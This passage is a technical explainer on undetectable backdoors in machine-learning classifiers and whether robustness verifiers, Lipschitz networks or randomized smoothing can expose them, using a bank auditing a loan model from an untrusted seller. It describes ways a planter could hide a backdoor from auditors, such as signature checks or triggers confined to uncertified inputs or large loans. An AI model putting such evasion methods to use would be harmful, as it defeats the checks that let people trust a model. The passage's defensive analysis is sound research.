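In general, an audit can refute a robustness claim but cannot establish one against someone capable of hiding a backdoor. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that Snoogle planted a backdoor. If the audit would catch 90% of ordinary backdoors without raising false alarms, and Snoogle would have used an ordinary one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If Snoogle would have used an undetectable backdoor, a clean result is almost equally likely with or without one, so the chance stays at about 10%. Repeating the audit or using a faster computer would not lower it, so the bank would need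 a different kind of evidence, such as a proof from the weights.

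## Whether undetectable backdoors rule out certification

Goldwasser and colleagues seem to rule out proving a classifier's robustness from its weights. They call undetectable backdoors "a significant roadblock towards provable methods for certifying adversarial robustness of a given classifier". Suppose an idealised training algorithm returns only classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm, then there are also classifiers for which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds apart.

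### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument has three premises:

- Honest training produces classifiers that are robust at some radius.
- The same training procedure has an undetectable backdoor whose edits fit within that radius, measured in the same norm.
- Certification is an efficient test, and it uses no more access to the model than the backdoor can withstand.

If these premises hold, no certification procedure can accept the honest models and reject the backdoored ones, because it would be an efficient test for telling them apart, which undetectability rules out. The argument is valid, but it applies only where the premises are true.

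No useful training procedure meets the robustness premise if it is taken literally. Any classifier that uses both labels has a boundary between them, and inputs next to the boundary have adversarial examples. But the argument also works if honest models are robust at a fair share of inputs, since the backdoored ones are robust at none. The radius must also be limited, because random inputs with d numbers typically have natural adversarial examples within about √d. The backdoors need much smaller edits than that, which leaves a range of radii where honest models could be robust and backdoored ones are not. For some tasks, efficient training can't meet even this weaker premise. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a learning task, described by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn, where every efficient training algorithm produces classifiers with adversarial examples, although a slower algorithm could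 learn a robust one from a reasonable amount of data.

The efficiency premise excludes exact verifiers, which would expose any of these backdoors if they had unlimited time. Researchers already knew that exact verification is NP-complete, but that result concerns the hardest networks, and the networks that training produces might all be easy to verify. An undetectable backdoor would add to this result by showing that honestly trained networks are typically hard to certify.

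### An auditor who can only query

When the auditor can only query the model, the signature construction gives a backdoor for every training procedure, as long as one-way functions exist and the input has room for a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues say their reasoning covers any future robust learning algorithm, which is correct for query access.

The backdoor's edit must still fit within the claimed radius. In a photograph with whole-number colour values, the signature changes each value by at most one step. No smaller change is possible, so every l-infinity claim with a radius above zero covers the edit. An l0 claim that allows only 100 changed values would not cover it, because a 512-bit signature changes more than 100 values in nearly every photograph.

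Suppose a query-only procedure certifies honest models at 60% of inputs, with a stated 0.1% chance of certifying wrongly. Queries can't distinguish honest models from their signature-backdoored versions, so the procedure must also certify the backdoored versions at 60% of inputs, to within a negligible difference. All those certificates are false, so the true chance of error is about 600 times the stated one. A query-only procedure can avoid this only by certifying almost nothing.

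Randomized smoothing produces robustness certificates using only queries to a classifier, but the certificates apply to a different classifier, which outputs the class that the original predicts most often on noisy copies of the input.

### An auditor who has the weights

An auditor who reads the weights can see the signature check, so that construction no longer hides the backdoor. Showing that certification is still ruled out then requires a white-box undetectable backdoor for the particular training procedure. Kalavasis and colleagues say that such backdoors are unlikely to exist for arbitrary training procedures.

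Undetectable backdoors are clearly impossible for some procedures, such as one that returns only linear classifiers like the toy loan classifier with its three weights. The bank can compute each applicant's exact distance from the boundary. Snoogle could deliver a linear classifier that a small edit would fool, but the bank would discover this with the same calculation.

So when the auditor has the weights, the reasoning covers only the robust learning algorithms for which someone has a white-box undetectable backdoor. These do not include algorithms whose models an efficient verifier can certify.

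### A sound verifier is a backdoor detector

This follows from the definitions of soundness and undetectability. Let V be an efficient, sound verifier that reads the weights, and let X be a random input that the bank can draw for itself. Suppose the backdoor works on every input and its edits fit within V's radius. Then every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example within the radius, and a sound verifier must refuse all of them:

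Pr[V certifies an honest model at X] = p

Pr[V certifies a backdoored model at X] = 0

The bank can therefore use V to test for backdoors. The test draws one input, runs V, and outputs 1 if V issues a certificate. It distinguishes honest models from backdoored ones with advantage p, but white-box undetectability requires every efficient test to have negligible advantage. So if p is non-negligible, no white-box undetectable backdoor of this kind exists for that training procedure.

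If V's certificates have a small chance δ of being wrong, the advantage is at least p − δ, and the conclusion still holds as long as p is noticeably larger than δ.

Suppose V certifies every honest model at 60% of inputs. The bank runs V on ten random applications, and V certifies none of them. The probability of this is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, with an honest model and 1 with a backdoored model. If the bank initially thought there was a 10% chance that Snoogle had planted such a backdoor and a 90% chance that it had trained the model honestly, it should now raise the first figure to about 99.9%. An undetectable backdoor would have left that figure at 10%, whatever efficient test the bank ran. If V issues at least one certificate, the bank knows that the model has no backdoor that works on every input at this radius.

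The calculation requires each honest model to be certifiable at 60% of inputs, and an average of 60% across honest models is not enough. If V certified six honest models in ten at every input and the other four at none, an honest model would produce ten refusals 40% of the time. The bank also can't tell from refusals whether Snoogle planted a backdoor or only trained the model carelessly, although it would have grounds to reject the model either way.

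A more cautious planter could make the backdoor work on only some inputs. In the example, the planter might confine it to the 40% of inputs that V doesn't certify. V's results would then look just like those for a model without a backdoor, and nothing in the argument rules this out. The certificates V issued would still be true, so no backdoor could change the label within the certified radius of those inputs, however it was planted or hidden.

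Part of this reasoning is older than the 2022 result. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) observes that some backdoors work like adversarial perturbations, so a certifiably robust model is also robust against equivalent backdoors. It adds that certification doesn't help against a backdoor whose trigger is a physical object in the scene or some feature of the content, since these are not small edits, and that a certificate in one norm may not cover an attack measured in another. Both limits apply equally to V as a detector. The reasoning extends easily to undetectability, because if certification succeeds on honest models and has to fail on backdoored ones, the difference in results is a way to detect the backdoor.

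Alam and Saalmann write in their lecture notes, directly after stating the query-access theorem, that a client has "no way of verifying" whether a model contains a backdoor. This is a fair summary for a bank that can only query the model, but it is too strong if the bank has the weights and a verifier can certify the model.

### Quiet planting

The same argument is common in research on random matrices and graphs, where it shows that certification is hard. One example, from *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems* (2019), is certifying an upper bound on xᵀWx, where W is a large symmetric matrix of Gaussian random numbers and the entries of the vector x all have the same size but can differ in sign. With the usual scaling, the maximum is about 1.53 for nearly every such matrix. The largest eigenvalue of W is quick to compute, but it proves only that the maximum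 is at most about 2.

No efficient algorithm can prove a bound noticeably below 2 for typical matrices, if a related detection problem is as hard as researchers believe. To show this, the paper describes how to hide a good vector x in the matrix by choosing its signs at random, then rotating the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues to line up with it. This leaves all the eigenvalues unchanged. The maximum for the altered matrix is close to 2, so a sound certifier cannot prove a bound noticeably below 2 for it. A certifier that proved such a bound for ordinary matrices would therefore solve the detection problem by distinguishing them from altered ones. Researchers call this way of hiding x quiet planting. A more obvious method, adding a large multiple of xxᵀ to W, is not quiet because it changes the largest eigenvalue.

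*Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016) applies similar reasoning to restricted isometry, the property that a matrix roughly preserves the length of every vector with few non-zero entries. Large random matrices usually have this property. The paper shows that an efficient way to certify the property could also be used to detect an unusually dense group of connections hidden in a random graph, which the authors assume is infeasible.

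In both examples, the ordinary objects have the property, but nobody can efficiently prove that a given one does. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same kind of argument about classifiers, where the property is robustness and the secretly altered object is the backdoored model.

This literature also shows why detecting and certifying are different problems. According to *Computational hardness of detecting graph lifts and certifying lift-monotone properties* (2024), earlier work somewhat conflated them. This caused no problems for planted clique, because simply adding a clique to a random graph already gives the best possible result on how hard certification is. In the matrix problem, the obvious planting is easy to detect, but certification is still hard. By analogy, a scanner that catches one type of backdoor doesn't show that the model can be certified, because another backdoor may exist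 that is harder to detect.

A failure to certify a model does not show that it has a quiet backdoor, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose. The 2024 paper says that direct proofs that certification is hard would be welcome, but that quiet planting provides evidence of hardness in cases that are otherwise inaccessible.

### Whether random-feature classifiers are robust

The best-known white-box backdoor, for random Fourier features, is undetectable under a lattice assumption, which supplies the second premise. It would block certification only if honest random-feature classifiers were also robust at the key's radius. In l2, that radius is 2d^(1/(2c)), which is more than 2 for every setting the theorem allows.

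Goldwasser and colleagues cite theory and experiments suggesting that networks with random hidden layers may be more robust than networks trained in the standard way. This comparison doesn't establish robustness at a radius above 2. Bogdanov and colleagues report that people without the key can efficiently outdo whoever planted the backdoor, which would be impossible if honest models were robust at that radius.

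A short calculation shows why the honest models are so fragile. Take an edit of l2 length r in a random direction. Each hidden unit has a weight vector g of length about √d, so the edit shifts ⟨g, x⟩ by a roughly Gaussian amount Z with standard deviation r. Averaging the unit's feature over that shift gives

E[cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + Z + b))] = exp(−2π²r²) × φ(x)

The factor exp(−2π²r²) is the correlation between a feature before and after the edit. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of features, so on average the edit shrinks the score by the same factor. This holds for any output weights, including weights chosen for robustness.

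| Length of the edit (l2) | Correlation between old and new features |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻³⁵ |

At length 0.5, less than 1% of the original score remains on average, and the rest of the new score is effectively random. Unless the original score was exceptionally large, the new label is close to a coin toss. An outsider can therefore change the label by trying random edits and checking the result after each one. This takes about two tries on average, and the chance that ten tries all fail is about 1 in 1,000.

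The outsider's edit is less than a quarter of the length of the key. Because the correlation depends only on the edit's length, changing a single input number by 0.5 will usually work as well as changing many numbers slightly, whereas the key changes up to d^(1/c) of them. Rescaling the inputs doesn't help the planter, because it stretches the key and the outsider's edit equally. The planter's advantage is that the key is certain to work on the first try, without any queries.

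This would explain why a random fake key reversed about half of the predictions in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*.

Honest random-feature classifiers are therefore not robust at the key's radius, and the robustness premise fails. A sound verifier can't distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one at this radius, but it must reject both because neither is robust, so this backdoor is not evidence about whether robust models can be certified.

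Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the construction's inventors, taught a different version of it in April 2026. In the lecture notes by Choi and Wu, the planter makes each ⟨g, s⟩, where s is the secret vector, close to a whole number instead of a half-integer. Adding s to an input then leaves every feature almost unchanged. The notes present this as a way to produce inputs that are far apart but get the same output. This use suits the distances better, because different labels are unremarkable for two inputs more than 2 apart, but all of their features are very unlikely to agree by chance.

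### A certified last layer

The backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe works even when the output weights come from certifiably robust training, but that training does not certify the whole classifier. A certificate for the last layer treats the features as its input. It guarantees that the label stays the same when the features change by less than a certain amount, but it does not limit how far a small edit to the original input can move the features.

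The earlier example with two hidden units shows the difference. The features were −0.37 and 0.77, the output weights were 0.8 and 0.6, and the score was 0.17. The weights have length 1, so the last layer is provably robust to any change in the features with an l2 length below 0.17. Adding the key changes the features to 0.37 and −0.77, which reverses the decision. The certificate is still true because this change has length 1.71, ten times what the certificate covers.

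Better training of the last layer can't close this gap. With 10,000 hidden units, the feature vector has a length of about 71, and no certificate for the last layer can cover a larger change than that, because moving all the features to zero brings the score to the boundary. A random edit of length r moves the feature vector by about

√(m × (1 − exp(−2π²r²)))

where m is the number of units. At r = 0.1 that is about 42, and at r = 0.5 it is almost 100, which is already beyond the reach of any certificate for the last layer. The key moves the feature vector by about 141, twice its own length.

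A certificate for the whole classifier has to account for the hidden layer too. One simple method divides the last layer's certified radius by the maximum factor by which the hidden layer can stretch an edit, about 2π(√m + √d). Even with the best possible last layer, this gives an l2 radius below 0.12 at a typical input. The backdoor key is more than 16 times longer than that, so certificates at this radius can be true of both honest and backdoored models and don't expose the backdoor.

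### Robust models without a proof that anyone can find

The obfuscated networks of Kalavasis and colleagues can meet all three premises even when the auditor has every weight, as long as the trainer limits how fast the original network's score can change and the inputs have enough digits to hide the backdoor's edits. In that case, under the paper's cryptographic assumptions, no efficient, sound verifier that reads only the weights can certify the honest models at more than a negligible share of inputs.

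A proof of robustness nevertheless exists, though the cryptography rules out finding one from the delivered weights alone. An honest seller could give the bank the original network and the random numbers used in the obfuscation. Sharing these would reveal the trade secrets the obfuscation was meant to protect, but the bank could then repeat the obfuscation, check that it produces exactly the delivered weights, and compute the robustness bound from the original network.

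The table applies the premises to each construction.

| Construction | Auditor's access | Are honest models robust at the backdoor's radius? | Is the backdoor undetectable? | Does it block certification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Queries | Yes, if training makes them robust | Yes | Yes |
| Signature check | Weights | Yes, if training makes them robust | No | No |
| Random Fourier features | Weights | No | Yes | No |
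| Random ReLUs | Weights | No | Yes, for suitable parameters | No |
| Obfuscation | Weights | Yes, if the trainer limits how fast the score can change | Yes | Yes |

The table omits the statistically undetectable backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues because its key doesn't produce nearby inputs with different labels. They write that an undetectable advantage for the trainer would make it impossible to certify the robustness of such networks, but they also say that Lipschitz limits mathematically certify robustness. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to distant inputs with nearly equal outputs and the second to small changes to an input.

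For ordinary deep networks, whether undetectable backdoors rule out certification depends on the training method. If honest certified training reliably gives results like the certified accuracy of about 65% that Melis and colleagues got for one network, the verifier can detect any backdoor that works on every photograph at the certified radius. The verifier proved almost nothing about the network they trained on adversarial examples, so a white-box undetectable backdoor could exist for networks of that kind. Nobody has proved that one does, and an efficient verifier that certified a fair share of those networks' inputs would rule out an undetectable backdoor that works on every input.

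## Certified training and verification of the delivered weights

A bank can certify a network that it bought from Snoogle, a trainer it doesn't trust. A certificate depends only on the delivered weights, so the bank can run a verifier on them itself and ignore whatever Snoogle says about the training. If a sound verifier certifies an application at some radius, no edit within that radius changes the decision, even if Snoogle kept a backdoor key. For certified inputs and edits within the certified radius, it is therefore too strong to conclude, as Goldwasser and colleagues do, that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a planted backdoor. How much this protects the bank in practice depends on how many inputs the verifier can certify, and at what radius.

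### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Consider a network that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and approves a loan if the score is above zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = 0.25 − h₁ − h₂

For an applicant at (0.5, 0.5), both neurons output zero and the score is 0.25. The bank wants to know whether changing each number by up to 0.1 could turn this approval into a refusal.

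The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₁ − x₂. After the ReLU, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2. If both reached 0.2, the score would be −0.15, so the verifier can't certify the applicant.

This bound is too pessimistic because the two neurons can't both reach 0.2 at the same time. The first reaches it only when x₂ is 0.6, and the second only when x₂ is 0.4. Intervals don't capture such dependencies, and in a deep network the resulting errors build up from layer to layer.

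Linear relaxation keeps some of the lost information. Between −0.2 and 0.2, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−0.2, 0) to (0.2, 0.2), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 0.2)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)/2 = x₁ − 0.3

Now x₂ cancels, and since x₁ is at most 0.6, the sum is at most 0.3. The score is therefore at least −0.05, which is closer but still not a proof.

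When a neuron raises the score instead of lowering it, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU, and it can choose the slope. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound it can. It came first in VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest.

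### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound finishes the proof. Each ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input. The verifier picks a neuron that could be in either state and treats the two states as separate problems.

If h₁ is off, the sum is h₂, which is at most 0.2, so the score is at least 0.05. If h₁ is on, the verifier can replace it with exactly x₁ + x₂ − 1, but the line for h₂ still leaves a lower bound of −0.05 on the score, so the verifier splits this case in two. If h₂ is off, the sum is h₁, which is also at most 0.2. If both are on, the sum is 2x₁ − 1, which is also at most 0.2. The score is at least 0.05 in all three cases, so no edit of this size can get the applicant refused.

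If an adversarial example did exist, repeated splitting would eventually isolate it. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

The search could take a very long time, though, because each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Fifty of them could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. Good bounds settle most cases early, but they don't remove the worst case, since exact verification is NP-complete.

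Verifying a network can be as hard as deciding whether a logic formula can be satisfied, as one set of VNN-COMP problems shows. The set consists of 100 random logic formulas, each translated into a network so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems, but the formulas had at most 100 variables. The same kind of translation works for much harder formulas, including ones that describe a cryptographic check.

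### Training a network that is easy to prove things about

Two equally robust networks can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Suppose we replace the two neurons in the example with a single one, ReLU(2x₁ − 1). The applicant still scores 0.25, and the lowest score within the radius is still 0.05. But interval arithmetic now finds that minimum immediately, because the network no longer has two neurons whose dependence on x₂ has to cancel.

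Certified training steers a network towards weights of this second kind. In interval-based training, the program computes bounds for each training image and penalises the network when the worst score within them is too low. The bounds are simple functions of the weights, so gradient descent can improve them just as it improves accuracy.

This can make the bounds very tight. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists a CIFAR-10 network trained purely on interval bounds for an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The network withstood attack on 35.4% of images, and a verifier certified nearly all of them (35.3% of images). But this training lowered accuracy, and the network labelled only 48.9% of unedited images correctly.

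Newer methods penalise the network less severely. One of them, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted mix of the loss from interval bounds and the loss from adversarial examples. The resulting network is too complicated to verify with interval bounds alone, so the verifier also uses branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report 57.19% accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP at the same radius, a gain of eight points in accuracy with no loss of certified accuracy.

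Other methods use a network trained on adversarial examples as a teacher for the network to be certified. Melis and colleagues do this, as does *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). The latter leaves out CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a setting in which it says networks with built-in Lipschitz limits have long held the record.

### Limits built into the layers

Lipschitz networks do not need branch and bound at all. If no edit of l2 length r can move the vector of class scores by more than L × r, the label is certain to stay the same within

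radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 × L)

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the basic theorem behind such networks. The scores come from running the network once, so a certificate takes very little computation once L is known.

Finding an L small enough to be useful is difficult. According to *LiST* (2026), computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually very loose. If each of ten layers can stretch an edit threefold, the bound is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and even a gap of 5 between the top two scores certifies a radius of only 0.00006.

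Lipschitz networks avoid this by using layers that cannot enlarge an edit. The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths. L is then at most 1, so a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of 36/255, the radius researchers most often report. To produce such leads, the training loss rewards a wide gap between the correct label's score and the highest other score.

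The largest networks of this kind are in Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), *LipNeXt*. Each block consists of orthogonal matrices, shifts that move some features to a neighbouring position in the image, and a function that takes the absolute value of some features. None of these can increase the distance between two inputs. The optimiser updates each matrix by small rotations, which it approximates to save time. The errors accumulate, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

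The bank can check the delivered weights without trusting that Snoogle did any of this correctly. It computes the largest singular value of each matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch an edit, and multiplies the results. This check matters even if the seller is honest, because some training methods only add a penalty that pulls the matrices towards orthogonality. Brau and colleagues note that those methods do not strictly guarantee the limit.

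A signature check would show up in this calculation because it has to change the outcome abruptly. In the 224 by 224 photograph, storing the signature changes the image by at most 0.09 in l2. An edit that small can overturn a lead of 0.5 only if the network's L is at least 4. Any correct upper bound on L would then also be at least 4, making the certified radius for that photograph too small to cover the edit. In practice, the check would need many steep layers, and the bound would probably be so large that the bank could certify almost nothing.

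### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows leading results from both families. The interval-based networks are those Ladner and colleagues describe. BRONet is the Lipschitz network from the 2025 paper on block reflector layers, and its figures come from Hu and colleagues, who cite them for comparison with LipNeXt.

| Images | Norm and radius | Network | Correct on unedited images | Certified accuracy |
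|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | Interval-based, 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Interval-based, 2026 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | BRONet, 2025 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | BRONet, 2025 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
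| ImageNet | l2, 1 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Both Lipschitz networks for CIFAR-10 and BRONet for ImageNet used extra training images from a generative model. Without extra images, LipNeXt's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 was 73.2%, and an even larger network had lower certified accuracy because it overfitted the small dataset.

The l2 results look better partly because the radius is smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 2/255 moves the image an l2 distance of 111/255. At a radius of 108/255, slightly less than that, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8%.

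An l2 radius of 36/255 allows 1,296 values (36²) to change by one step each. The Ed25519 signature and its label bit take up at most 513 values, so a certificate at this radius rules out that signature backdoor for the photograph in question. It does not rule out a backdoor that uses a Dilithium2 signature, which typically changes nearly 10,000 values. A radius of 1 allows 65,025 values to change by one step each, which is enough to cover both signatures, but certified accuracy on ImageNet is only about half as high. An l-infinity certificate at 2/255 also covers both.

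ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 41.2% is far above chance, but a buyer would still give up a lot of accuracy, since ordinary classifiers label well over 80% of the images correctly. LipNeXt kept improving with size up to two billion parameters, most clearly in accuracy, so the gap may narrow.

### How large a network a verifier can handle

Lipschitz certificates work for networks with billions of parameters because the designers chose every layer to make the Lipschitz bound easy to calculate. Verifiers that accept other network designs have to search for a proof or a counterexample, and the VNN-COMP competition measures how well they do this.

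In 2026, the main track had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and a verifier called Vibecheck solved 3,108. Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. A bank could therefore run two separately written verifiers on the same weights to help guard against bugs in either.

The success rate partly reflects which problems the participants chose to submit, so a breakdown by type of network is more useful.

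| Network | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network for 200 kinds of small image | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Residual networks for 100 kinds of small image | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest of these, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided. The problem sets for the other networks exclude images that a simple bound can certify, so they understate how well a verifier does on ordinary images. Even so, the transformers are tiny by current standards, and the verifier failed on more than a third of their problems. Transformers are also difficult for the Lipschitz approach, because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues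 know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Verification still takes a lot of computation after certified training. For the interval-based networks, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 test cases and ran out of time on 2,994 of them. For the network with 66.04% certified accuracy, 6.58% of cases timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62%. A wider version scored higher on unedited images but had a certified accuracy of only 60.28%. Because 14.33% of its cases timed out, it may still be the more robust of the two. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors per machine to calculate certified accuracies like these.

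### A signature check under a verifier

Suppose Snoogle trains a network that a verifier can certify at a particular loan application, then adds a signature check and delivers the modified network to a bank. When the bank runs the verifier on the delivered weights, the outcome depends on the kind of verifier.

A sound verifier cannot certify the application, because the edit that inserts a valid signature now changes the decision. An incomplete verifier now returns "unknown" because its bounds can't rule out an override. Each bit of the signature can be 0 or 1, so the bounds on almost every unit in the signature check allow both values, including those on the final unit, which decides whether to override the loan decision.

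A complete verifier keeps splitting cases in search of a counterexample. The original network had no adversarial example within the radius, so any counterexample must be an input on which the delivered network's output differs from the original's. The outputs differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so the verifier would have to forge a signature to find a counterexample.

For Ed25519, the best known attacks take around 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second about ten trillion years. The verifier is still formally complete, but the bank will see only a timeout. General-purpose verifiers don't detect a signature check the way an expert might.

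Careful search of the weights can find planted flaws that an attack suite would miss, as long as finding them does not require breaking a cryptographic scheme. Ordinary gradient attacks fail on SoundnessBench, the set of VNN-COMP problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A basic verifier that combines such an attack with linear bounds found none of the counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 across the 60 problems.

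With the signature check, the bank never sees the flaw and has to interpret "unknown" or a timeout. Either result is informative only if an honest model would have been certified. If Snoogle promised 66% certified accuracy and the verifier certifies none of the bank's test applications, the promise is false and the bank should reject the network. But if Snoogle sold a network trained only on adversarial examples, the same result would mean little, because verifiers can prove almost nothing about honest networks of that kind either. A single timeout also means little, because up to 14% of cases timed out for honest networks with certified training.

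The bank should therefore settle the terms before training starts. It can require a certified accuracy at a stated norm and radius, name the verifier and the time limit, and measure the result on applications that Snoogle has never seen. If the true rate is 66%, the rate measured on 300 applications will usually be within about five points of it. Snoogle can use any training method, because the bank can check the property it is paying for.

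### What the certificates leave uncovered

A network can pass this test and still contain a backdoor. Suppose Snoogle adds a signature check that switches on only when the requested amount is above one million. For a request of 20,000, simple bounds show that the check stays off for every input within the radius, and the verifier certifies the decision as before. Every certificate is true, but Snoogle can still sell approvals for loans above one million. If few applications in the bank's sample ask for that much, the certified accuracy will barely change.

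The bank could look for such gaps by measuring certified accuracy separately for groups of applicants, such as those who request large amounts. This would expose the million-pound check, since the verifier would certify nobody above the threshold. But a planter can define the affected group by any combination of fields, and the bank can't test every combination.

Certificates for test applications don't carry over to new applicants, so the bank also has to run the verifier on each application as it arrives and refer any the verifier can't certify to staff. This is practical for Lipschitz networks, where a certificate takes one run of the network, but less practical if each decision may need 1,000 seconds of branch and bound.

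Snoogle's customers would gain nothing from this system unless the staff approved them. The verifier checks the edited application that the customer submits. If the backdoor caused the approval, restoring the original digits would reverse it, so the original application is an adversarial example for the edited one. A sound verifier must therefore refuse to certify the fraudulent approval, as long as the radius covers the edit.

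For networks with few inputs, it may also be possible to prove a property for every possible input at once. One VNN-COMP problem set covers control systems described by two to six numbers, with properties that must hold for all allowed states, and three verifiers solved all 12 problems. No useful classifier is robust at every input, so a bank can't demand that, but it could ask for other properties across the whole input range, for example that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. The competition's newest problem format can express such comparisons between two runs of the same network.

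Each certificate also covers only edits measured in its own norm. The version of BRONet trained without extra images has a certified accuracy of 70.6% at an l2 radius of 36/255. When its developers attacked it with l-infinity edits of up to 8/255, it classified only 21.0% of images correctly. Such an edit can have an l2 length of 443/255, about 12 times the certified radius, so this result is consistent with the certificates. The problem may be worse for loan applications, because replacing one job title with a near-synonym could change several input numbers by a large amount, and no small radius in any of the usual norms would cover that change.

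Finally, a certified decision can still be wrong. Snoogle could train the classifier to approve anyone with a certain rare combination of employer and postcode. A verifier might well certify those approvals, because small edits don't reverse them. If the combination is rare enough, it won't appear in the bank's sample, so the certified accuracy won't reflect these wrong approvals.

### Proofs that the seller supplies

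So far, the bank has searched for the proof itself, but Snoogle could do this and deliver the proof with the network. For the two-neuron example, the proof would list the three cases and the straight lines used in each, and the bank would only have to confirm that the cases cover everything and that each bound is above zero. A proof for a large network might contain millions of cases, but checking them is still much easier than finding which neurons to split and which lines to use.

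The program that checks the proof can also be far simpler than a competitive verifier, so less can go wrong with it. VNN-COMP currently requires a verifier that reports a counterexample to supply it, and the organisers run the network to confirm it, but a verifier that reports robustness supplies nothing they can check. Ladner and colleagues cite a growing body of research on generating proofs, and describe requiring them as a longer-term goal for the competition.

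Short proofs of robustness cannot exist for every robust network unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. This matters less to a seller, who needs a proof only for the network it is selling and can train that network to have a short one. A seller may also know facts that make a proof easy to find. For the obfuscated networks, the original network and the random numbers are enough.

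Snoogle's backdoor key does not help it cheat here, because a correct checker never accepts a proof of a false claim. The arrangement works best for a fixed set of test applications. For each new applicant, the bank would have to wait for another proof from Snoogle or go back to running a verifier itself.

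## Randomized smoothing of a classifier nobody trusts

A verifier is useful only if training has made the network easy to analyse. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, even one whose weights the bank can't read, because it certifies a new classifier that the bank builds around the delivered one. For each input, the bank makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the delivered classifier on all the copies and takes the most common label.

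Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how robust the new classifier is. Call the delivered classifier f and the smoothed one g. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label. If p is above 1/2, no edit to x with an l2 length below R changes g's label, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A share of 0.50 gives 0, 0.84 gives about 1, and 0.99 gives 2.33.

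In the 224 by 224 photograph, with colour values on a 0-to-1 scale, the signature backdoor's edit had an l2 length of at most 0.09. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58 if 99% of noisy copies get the same label, and 0.06 if only 60% do. The share has to be at least 64% for the radius to cover the edit.

The bank can only estimate the share. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely label and 100,000 new ones to compute p, leaving at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is wrong. If p is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains. Earlier work on smoothing had looser bounds. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Cohen and colleagues were the first to derive a provably optimal certificate.

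### Why the classifier can be malicious

The noisy copies of an input form a cloud around it. The noisy copies of an edited input form a second cloud of the same shape, shifted by the edit. If the shift is small compared with σ, the clouds largely overlap, so the share of each label in the first cloud limits its share in the second.

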